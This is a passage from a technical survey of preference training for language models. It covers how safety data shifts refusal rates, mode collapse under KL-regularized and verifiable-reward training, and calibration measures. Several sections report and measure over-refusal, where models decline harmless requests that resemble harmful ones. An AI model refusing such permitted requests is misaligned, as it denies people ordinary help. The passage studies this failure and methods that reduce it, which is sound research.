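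The comparison has some weaknesses. Five percent of the training set is only about 18 pairs, and none of the conditions used a random 5%, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when the share was larger. The gold runs also used a learning rate one fifth that of the other runs, which by itself would limit the damage. The comparison was fair to the fine-tuning term, though, because the researchers chose its weight to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

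*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also supports the fine-tuning term. A version of DPO with this term largely avoided the fall in preferred responses, but the study did not test whether they would have fallen without it.

The SORRY-Bench experiment covers two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and one set of a few hundred prompts. It has no data on helpfulness. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the results can't show whether the filtered data also made the models refuse harmless requests.

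### What each kind of pair teaches

Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two compliant answers, and refusal rates dropped both times, as they had with the full dataset.

To help separate the possible reasons, suppose a harmful request has two possible refusals, R1 and R2, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and two harmful answers, H1 and H2, with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08. The refusal rate starts at 0.80. The table shows the rate after one DPO step of size 1 with β = 1 and independent logits, and the intended result of each form of rejecting.

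| Labelled pair | Refusal rate after one step | Filtering | Strict rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 over R2 | 0.83 | keeps R1 and R2 | keeps only R1 |
| H1 over H2 | 0.76 | keeps R1 and R2 | keeps only H1 |
| R1 over H1 | 0.88 | keeps R1 and R2 | keeps only R1 |

Even in this simple setting, training on a pair of harmful answers lowers the refusal rate, because the label rewards the better-written one. As with the earlier pair of bad outputs, D and E, the label doesn't show that both answers are bad, so filtering can't use it to remove both. A developer would have to train on the two answers as separate bad examples, or replace the preferred one with a refusal.

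When both responses are refusals, training with independent logits would slightly raise the refusal rate, so the drop in the experiment must come from the parameters that responses share. Lowering the probability of R2 also lowers the probability of similar responses, including R1. If training lowered R1 to 0.40 and R2 to 0.02, the odds of R1 over R2 would rise from 1.7 to 20 and the loss would fall, but the model would comply 58% of the time.

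Outranking is still a reasonable goal when both responses are refusals and one is more useful. For example, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) scores refusals on whether they offer a safe alternative. But the benefit is small compared with the risk of making all refusals less likely, so such pairs need a loss that keeps the overall probability of refusal from falling.

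All three goals favour the refusal when a pair contains one refusal and one non-refusal, which makes these pairs the safest to train on. The gold pairs were of this kind, as were the safety pairs that Janiak and colleagues trained on, since they selected only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Developers could apply the same rule to a model's own responses without computing CHES if they have a judge that recognises refusals. But a model that already refuses reliably would rarely produce such pairs. This is a drawback of on-policy data, which worked well in several of the experiments in the previous section.

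When a request is harmless, the model should help rather than refuse. Two helpful answers are both acceptable, and outranking can teach the model which is better. If one of the responses is a needless refusal, training should make that refusal less likely. Nvidia's pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano, described earlier, include needless refusals.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the usual definition of this over-refusal, which is declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

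A safety score alone can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets a high safety score. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a study of how to select preference pairs for safety training, therefore also tests its models on the harmless prompts in XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also audits models for both needless refusals and harmful compliance.

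Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal with the learning dynamics that Ren and Sutherland used to study squeezing. When training on a prompt x and response y, the log-probabilities at another prompt x′ change by approximately

Δ log π(· | x′) = −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at x, and A converts changes in the logits at x′ into changes in log-probability. K measures how much of the update at x carries over to x′. It is the product of the two prompts' logit gradients, so it is large when the same parameters affect the logits of both prompts in similar ways. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of a response, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

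In a simplified example, suppose a model starts with a 5% chance of refusing a harmful request and the same chance of refusing a harmless look-alike. Training raises the log-odds of refusing the harmful request by 5, which takes its refusal rate to 89%. If 80% of that log-odds change carries over to the harmless request, the model refuses it 74% of the time, compared with 19% if only 30% carries over.

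To measure how far refusals spread, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. For part of the training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

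They also estimated K for 25 prompts of each type. The similarity between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes stayed high throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore did little to help the model tell them apart.

This training used a likelihood loss on refusals, not a preference loss. It shows that pursuing rejecting through shared parameters can make a model less helpful on harmless requests, but not how this effect compares with DPO's. The filtered model itself would not have this problem, because it would still give the helpful answers to those requests.

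### Separating requests that look alike

Lu and colleagues try to reduce the similarity before any safety training. Their method, DCR, adds a stage of contrastive learning, which pulls the internal representations of similar examples together and pushes those of different examples apart. They used 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes, applied the contrastive loss at a middle layer, and froze all later layers. They then did ordinary safety fine-tuning.

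The method rests on a theorem that bounds K in terms of the similarity between the two prompts' representations at the middle layer. Reducing that similarity lowers the bound but does not guarantee a lower K. However, the researchers measured K between harmful prompts and look-alikes and found that it fell substantially.

The next table compares DCR with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that adds the harmless look-alikes, paired with helpful answers. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answered, then the percentage of its responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

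| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With harmless look-alikes | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 72 / 72 | 69 / 77 | 83 / 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 / 95 | 53 / 95 | 71 / 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 / 93 | 59 / 91 | 85 / 91 |

DCR greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety. The gains on XSTest were also large, but its prompts were part of the contrastive training data, so OR-Bench is the better test. DCR also lost some general ability. On Llama, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%, and an automatic judge preferred DCR's answers to the ordinary model's only 46% of the time. A word filter identified the refusals, so a poor answer still counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase.

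A later test of DCR was less favourable. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models with DCR, using a shared strategy for building the over-refusal data. DCR beat ordinary fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons on harmless prompts, although it did better on the hard portion of OR-Bench with all three models. This was not a direct replication, because the fine-tuning baseline included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, and the chat models already had safety training. Chen and colleagues were also comparing DCR with their own method.

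They investigate why models still refuse harmless requests when the training data contains the right answers. Let g_harm be the average gradient of the loss on harmful prompts with refusals. For a harmless look-alike, let g_refuse be the gradient that training would have if the target were a refusal, and g_help the gradient for the helpful answer. A small step on the harmful prompts changes the look-alike's log-odds of refusal over the helpful answer by about

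η⟨g_harm, g_refuse − g_help⟩

The model becomes more likely to refuse the look-alike whenever g_harm aligns more closely with g_refuse than with g_help. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat. Refusals are repetitive, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up over many examples, while those of helpful answers vary more.

Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the refusal gradients, removes them from the updates on harmless look-alikes, and adds a contrastive loss. On the hard portion of OR-Bench, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 26% of harmless prompts before this training, 66% after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% after GOAL. Its score on a separate safety benchmark was 96% in all three cases. This suggests that, at least on these tests, a model can answer many more harmless requests and still refuse as many harmful ones.

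### Over-refusal under different losses

Few studies compare over-refusal across preference losses. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is poorly suited to refusals because its gradient shrinks once the refusal's probability has risen enough relative to the harmful answer's. Their loss, DOOR, combines a likelihood loss on refusals with negative preference optimization on harmful answers. The likelihood loss keeps its full weight however large the margin between the two answers becomes.

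Such a loss caused less over-refusal than DPO, although one might expect it to cause more. The table shows the percentage of XSTest prompts that each model refused. Each method also included a likelihood loss on ordinary instructions to preserve general ability.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Likelihood loss on refusals | 39.6 | 40.0 |
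| DPO | 45.6 | 43.8 |
| DOOR | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| DOOR with extra weight on key refusal words | 44.0 | 44.0 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO's higher rate may come from a shift towards responses outside the training data, which its loss does not penalize. Putting extra weight on refusal words also increased over-refusal.

The differences in refusal rates are more informative than the rates themselves, because some of the refused prompts may have been unsafe. The starting rates are surprisingly high, and the test used 350 supposedly safe prompts from XSTest, while other studies count only 250. On Llama, DPO's increase equals about 16 prompts.

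Longer training often reduced over-refusal and made the models safer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is no clear trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. That fits the results for DCR and GOAL, where better separation of the two kinds of request improved one behavior without making the other much worse.

Janiak and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to compare DPO and KTO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, and ORPO, which adds a pairwise term based on odds to a likelihood loss on the preferred response. Their safety score combines harmful answers, needless refusals and a broader rating of harmlessness. PPO and DPO scored best. ORPO scored worst, and its score dropped sharply on unfamiliar data, so a likelihood term on the preferred response doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on new prompts. The combined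 score doesn't separate harmful answers from needless refusals, and the researchers measured needless refusals only on ordinary instructions, not on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which models are most likely to refuse by mistake.

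## Effects on output diversity

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few of the acceptable answers. This usually matters little when the model refuses a harmful request, because one refusal is about as good as another, but it is a loss when the request is for a story or a proof, which can have many good answers.

One way to measure it is to draw two acceptable outputs at random and ask how often they differ. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, call this pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD). If q_c is the share of acceptable outputs that use solution c, then

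PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

It is 0 when every acceptable output is the same, and 1 − 1/m when m solutions are equally common. In the five-output example, only A and B are acceptable:

| Distribution | Probability of an acceptable output | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.496 |
| Filtering | 1 | 0.496 |
| Strict rejecting | 1 | 0 |
| Bad model that still outranks | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Strict rejecting removes all diversity by definition. Filtering leaves the mix of good outputs unchanged, so it can't make a repetitive model more diverse. If the reference model gives the same good answer 99% of the time, so does the filtered model. Ranking output A above output C is compatible with any mix of A and a third output B, so the effect of outranking on diversity depends on the loss and on how training proceeds.

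### Small reward gaps and inherited ratios

A reward model rarely gives two equally good texts exactly the same score. As an earlier section showed, even a small gap makes the KL-regularized optimum approach strict rejecting instead of filtering as β falls. The next table shows how quickly this happens when A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.9:

| β | Multiplier on the odds of A to B | A's share of the good outputs | PCMD |
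|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 0.99996 | 0.0001 |

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that developers commonly use a β of 0.001, at which the multiplier exceeds 10⁴³. A perfectly trained model would then write only A, so on this account mode collapse can be the correct solution to the problem the developer set.

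When two outputs have exactly equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model at every β. This ratio can be extreme for long texts. If the tokens of one correct 100-token proof are on average 10% less probable than those of another, the second proof is about 38,000 times as probable under the reference model. Filtering also keeps this ratio.

If the less probable output has the higher reward, exactly one value of β makes the two equally likely:

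β = (reward gap) / (gap in reference log-probability)

In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one output has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other has 1.0 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.13. At β = 0.3 the first is about three times as likely as the second, and at β = 0.05 the second is 22 times as likely as the first. Both therefore appear regularly only within a fairly narrow range of β, and a different pair would need a different range.

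### The direction of the penalty

Many researchers blame collapse on the form of the penalty. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is a reverse KL, and swapping the two distributions gives a forward KL. Textbooks describe minimizing a reverse KL as "mode seeking" and minimizing a forward KL as "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this contrast matters mainly when a model can't represent its target, as in Dymetman's example of a model that chose each token from only the previous one. A flexible model can reach the target under either divergence, so they examine the target itself.

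With a forward penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Applying both formulas to the five outputs, again with rewards of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for the rest, gives:

| Penalty | A | B | C, D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.00005 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 0.776 | 0.180 | 0.043 |
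| Reverse KL, β = 0.01 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.01 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.0045 |

With the forward KL penalty, the model collapses more slowly as β falls, but it still ends with all its probability on A, and until then it leaves more probability on the bad outputs. Under both penalties, outputs with equal rewards keep their probability ratio from the reference model. These results don't apply to fitting a model to filtered samples, which also minimizes a forward KL but has the filtered model as its optimum.

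GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), applies to outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. It picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor z and gives each of the others the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The second term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor. If A is the anchor and β = 0.1, B's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.018, and the optimum gives A and B the same probability. MARA therefore makes good outputs equally likely, whereas filtering would keep their original proportions. A uniform target over acceptable texts is risky because long texts have vast numbers of clumsy rewordings, and under this target each one that the reward model accepts is as probable as the natural wording.

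In one test, Qwen 2.5 3B earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up producing a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both answers about equally often.

Results were weaker on open-ended chat. One baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each according to how its reward compares with the group's average. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity of meaning, measured with text embeddings, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 under every method.

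### When the outputs reflect different tastes

Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it "preference collapse" when a model virtually ignores a minority's preference. If 51% of raters prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is only 0.04, but a model that maximizes reward will always write that response. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.01 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, it will write that response 98% of the time.

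A large β doesn't solve the problem, because the reference model can also heavily favor one response. Suppose 60% of raters prefer tea to coffee and the reference model suggests coffee 99 times as often. At β = 1, the optimal policy suggests tea only 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided reference models are common. When they sampled two responses from Llama 2 7B, the model's relative probability for one of them was usually close to 0 or 1, perhaps because the responses differed in length.

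Xiao and colleagues propose an alternative target, preference matching, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. If 60% of raters prefer tea to coffee, the model suggests tea 1.5 times as often as coffee. This is stricter than outranking because it specifies how much more likely the preferred response should be, as well as which response should be more likely. They want it only for prompts about opinion or taste.

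To find a training objective with this target, they add an unknown function R(π) to the reward and maximize Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)). At the maximum, the derivative for every output must satisfy

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = constant

Preference matching requires rᵢ = log πᵢ + constant. Substituting this gives (πR)′ = −log π + constant, and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants don't affect the optimum. For example, C₂/π contributes the same total whatever the probabilities are. The average of −log π is the entropy of the model's outputs, so preference matching means maximizing reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy and no reference model.

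Preference matching does not reject any output. With rewards of 1 for A and B and 0 for the rest, it gives A and B a probability of 0.32 each and the three bad outputs 0.12 each, so E becomes more probable than at the start. This is a serious defect for text, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible responses. OPT 1.3B, an older open model, wrote unreadable text after training with the plain version of preference matching. Its perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF.

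Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses above a threshold of reference probability and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the others. With β = 1, this lowered the divergence between Llama 2 7B's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but it did not clearly make the outputs more varied. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while responses became more than twice as long. These entropy values are so small that they appear to be averages per token. If so, the total entropy of a response may have risen.

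### Two penalties inside one

Preference matching drops the reference model entirely, but a developer can also keep part of its influence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity that makes this possible:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The entropy H(π) favours variety, while the other term favours outputs that are already probable under the reference model. The same work concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability whenever the reference does. That is true but offers little practical protection, because a nonzero probability can be as small as B's 0.00004 in the earlier table.

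If the two terms have separate weights, a for entropy and b for the reference, the optimum becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y) / a)

Setting b to half of a turns reference odds of 100 to 1 between two equally good outputs into 10 to 1. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives preference matching. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this separation in a pairwise loss:

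−log σ(a · log(π(preferred | x) / π(dispreferred | x)) − b · log(π_ref(preferred | x) / π_ref(dispreferred | x)))

They report more varied outputs than with DPO. The loss has the same form as the one Chen and colleagues used to study ranking accuracy, with γ in place of b/a. A lower ratio therefore also makes it easier to correct pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. But it flattens the reference model's distribution over all outputs, so unlabelled bad outputs that were rare can become more common unless the reward keeps them rare.

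### Drift between equally good outputs

In the test with "1" and "2", both answers had the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio between them. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the near-total collapse must have come from the training process. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace such drift to the way expected reward weights each output by its own probability. This is the drift towards strict rejecting described earlier for rewards without a penalty, and it is slow compared with the rise in accuracy. In the five-output example, with very small steps and independent logits, A starts out 1.2 times as probable as B. The ratio is 3.7 when the model reaches 98% accuracy and 10 at 99.5%, so a developer who keeps training for the last 1.5 points loses much of the remaining diversity.

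Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable and say that neither entropy bonuses nor KL penalties prevent it as long as the objective is still expected return. But adding either one changes the objective. If A had become ten times as probable as B, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would reduce A's effective reward by 0.21 relative to B's, which pulls the ratio back towards 1.2. At β = 0.001 the difference is only 0.002, which training noise could easily hide. Their claim is therefore best read as applying to training with no penalty or a very weak one.

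They propose dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, treated as a constant. The logits then change at the rate rᵢ − πᵢ Σ rⱼ, which is zero when every outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With rewards of 1 for A and 0.9 for B, their probabilities would settle at 0.53 and 0.47. An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes mode collapse to the update rule and describes another rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

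Making probability proportional to reward suits rewards that are zero for every unacceptable answer. If mediocre answers have a reward of 0.5, each gets half the probability of an excellent answer, and together they may get most of the total probability. The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples, so it needs a way to tell when two responses amount to the same outcome. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region and the corrected version of GRPO covered all four, although both had an entropy bonus. The correction reduced the distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

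Sampling noise also reduces output diversity. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that policy-gradient training with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and no KL penalty has the same loss as fine-tuning on the correct answers the model has just sampled. Training therefore makes each sampled correct answer more likely, even when the model no longer makes mistakes. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points, and the variety of its routes kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%. A KL penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy somewhat.

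### Training on answers marked right or wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to mark each answer right or wrong. It rejects in the literal sense, because it aims to make every wrong answer improbable and rewards all right answers equally. Without a penalty, filtering and strict rejecting therefore score equally well, as an earlier section explained.

Researchers usually check for lost diversity with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability P on each attempt,

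pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over problems. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. A second model always solves five of the problems and never solves the others, so both of its scores are 50%. The second is better on a single attempt and much worse on sixteen.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write database queries. The next table gives accuracy (with the model always taking its most likely token) and pass@16 on Bird, the benchmark that matches the training data. It also gives pass@16 on Spider, another query benchmark, and the average of several pass@k scores on mathematics, which was not in the training data.

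| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The last two rows are versions of the paper's own method, which splits the training problems into two groups. On problems that the starting model solves in at least six of eight attempts, training only keeps the model close to stored correct answers. On the rest, training maximizes reward with no penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric compromise between the two directions of KL.

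Li and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, because their method also changes which problems the penalty applies to. On Bird, the reverse and forward versions are nearly equal at pass@16. They differ on unfamiliar tasks, where training on old correct answers may help the model retain its abilities regardless of the divergence used. In the forward version, this amounts to fine-tuning on filtered samples from the starting model. When they used all the training data for both parts of the method, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the starting model's score, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4.

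Pass@k sometimes rises after training. GRPO raised Qwen 2.5 Math 7B's average pass@k on seven mathematics benchmarks from 65.4 to 67.7, although its score on AIME 2025, one of the hardest, fell from 56.7 to 50.0.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame the reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, adds a term to GRPO that compares the model's relative probabilities for a group of sampled answers with a target based on the rewards. Answers with equal rewards get equal shares of the target, so the term raises the probability of the less likely of two correct answers. On hard optimization problems, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best, DMPO raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. This is indirect evidence about diversity, since a model could also improve by finding one better strategy. The term protects only answers that appear in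 the sample, so it can't protect B once B is too rare to be sampled.

### Penalizing only the wrong answers

If collapse comes from reinforcing whichever correct answers are sampled, one remedy is to penalize wrong answers instead. Changing the rewards for correct and wrong answers from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 leaves the expected gradient the same, because it subtracts a constant from every reward. The individual updates differ a great deal, however. If the odds of A over B, two correct answers, start at 1.20, one step of size 1 that reinforces a sample of A raises them to 3.10, and one that reinforces a sample of B lowers them to 0.42. A step that penalizes a sample of C, a wrong answer, raises them only to 1.26. With the 0 and −1 rewards, updates also stop once the model no longer samples wrong answers.

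Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared training only on wrong answers with training only on correct answers to mathematics problems. Training only on wrong answers improved pass@k at every k up to 256 and often matched PPO and GRPO. Training only on correct answers improved pass@1 but worsened pass@k at large k. Lowering the probability of wrong answers, which causes so much trouble in DPO, can therefore be safer for diversity than raising the probability of correct ones. One likely reason is that the model samples these wrong answers itself, so they tend to be fairly probable, and pushing them down causes only mild squeezing.

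The protection is incomplete. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that the squeezing effect also occurs in GRPO when it penalizes improbable wrong answers. They tracked Qwen 2.5 Math 7B during training and found that pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not rise steadily, even with more training problems. This is consistent with squeezing, but the drift and noise described above would produce the same result. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found the GRPO counterpart of likelihood displacement, in which correct responses gain little probability or even lose some.

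Huo and colleagues alternate GRPO with phases that fine-tune the model on its own earlier samples, especially improbable ones. On BRUMO, a set of 30 competition problems, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@128 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. Some of the earlier samples are wrong answers, so the method partly undoes GRPO's rejection of them to keep the distribution broad.

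### Counting different solutions

A model can have a perfect pass@k and still solve each problem in only one way. Counting the distinct correct solutions among k samples doesn't isolate diversity either, because the count also rises with accuracy. A model that is right 10% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions produces an average of 0.67 distinct correct solutions in eight samples. A model that is always right but uses one of two solutions 90% of the time produces 1.57, even though its PCMD is lower (0.18 versus 0.50).

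d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, in which the program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it uses. The tasks include colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic and writing Python code. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task, and PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons while accuracy held steady or improved. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

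The collapse was greater in frontier models. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 99.1% of the questions on the first three difficulty levels correctly, but their average PCMD was 0.232, about what 1.3 equally common solutions would give. The most diverse model with under 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its questions correctly. On one set of graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were valid, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Making more attempts added few solutions. Python problems have several hundred solutions on average, and 512 attempts found between one and four.

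The results for frontier models don't show what caused the concentration, because they include no measurements of the same models before reinforcement learning. The Qwen experiments include that comparison and show that training that rejects wrong answers can end up much closer to strict rejecting than to filtering.

d'Aliberti and colleagues counter this by storing one correct example of each solution that the model finds during training, then repeatedly fine-tuning on all the stored examples with equal weight. A solution that has become too rare to sample still gets support. On a model with half a billion parameters, their main version raised pass@8 by 90% relative to the GRPO variant and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. When they weighted the examples by how often the model had found each solution, diversity was lower.

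They also compared replay with a KL penalty towards the starting model. Averaged over three kinds of task, the penalty reduced accuracy more for the same diversity, but it did better on the Python and meal-planning tasks, where the starting model's outputs were already varied. Like filtering, a penalty can preserve only the diversity that the reference model has, while replay is limited to solutions that sampling has found.

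### Raters who favour typical text

These explanations all concern the objective or the training process, but collapse could also come from the labels. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They found that when raters had judged responses to the same prompt equally correct, they tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the one that was more probable under a base language model.

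Suppose the reward that a model learns from such ratings is the true quality plus α log π_ref(y | x), where α measures the strength of the bias. The KL-regularized optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality / β)

Equally good outputs no longer keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. With α = β = 0.1, odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1, and lowering β to 0.01 makes them 10¹¹ to 1. Better optimization makes this worse, because the model is learning to produce what raters score highly. Preference matching would also reproduce the bias, because its target is the raters' preferences.

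Typicality bias can't explain the collapse in RLVR, where a program grades the answers and familiar wording doesn't raise the score. In ordinary preference training, this bias may act together with small reward gaps and a low β, but none of these experiments measures their relative importance.

Outranking reproduces raters' bias toward familiar responses. If raters prefer A to B because A is more familiar, a model that matches their ranking must favour A, and DPO with a single label then keeps widening the gap between A and B. Strict rejecting removes the unfamiliar response altogether. Filtering is unaffected by the bias if raters judge only whether each response is acceptable and don't mistake unfamiliar answers for unacceptable ones.

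## Effects on calibration

A model may answer X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time because both answers are good, or because it is uncertain which one is right. If it is uncertain, the 60% is useful only if answers given that probability are right about 60% of the time. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy in this way at every level of confidence.

Preference matching aims for a second kind of calibration, which concerns people's preferences. If 75% of raters prefer one response to another, a model calibrated in this sense makes the first three times as probable as the second. The two kinds of calibration can conflict. If most raters prefer a wrong answer because it sounds assured, a model that matches their preferences will be too confident in it.

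### Two ways to measure calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model is 90% confident in ten answers, of which seven are right, and 60% confident in ten others, of which six are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

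A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is informative. A model that is right on 65% of questions and always reports 65% has an ECE of 0. So does a model that reports 95% on half the questions and 35% on the other half, and is right at those rates. Only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that training to minimize ECE doesn't reward separating good answers from bad ones.

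Proper scoring rules do reward it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define a scoring rule as proper if its expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p. One example is the Brier score, (q − a)², where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, the expected Brier score is 0.24 at q = 0.6 and 0.40 at q = 1. The absolute error |q − a| is not proper, because its expected value falls from 0.48 at q = 0.6 to 0.40 at q = 1, which rewards exaggeration. The Brier score also distinguishes between the two models with an ECE of 0. The model that always reports 65% scores 0.23, and the more informative one scores 0.14.

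### One question under three objectives

Suppose that, given the information available to the model, the answer to a question is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. The table compares four ways of dividing the model's probability between X and Y.

| Split between X and Y | Expected negative log-likelihood | Expected reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | X ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
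| 51/49 | 0.689 | 0.502 | yes |
| 60/40 | 0.673 | 0.52 | yes |
| 90/10 | 0.984 | 0.58 | yes |
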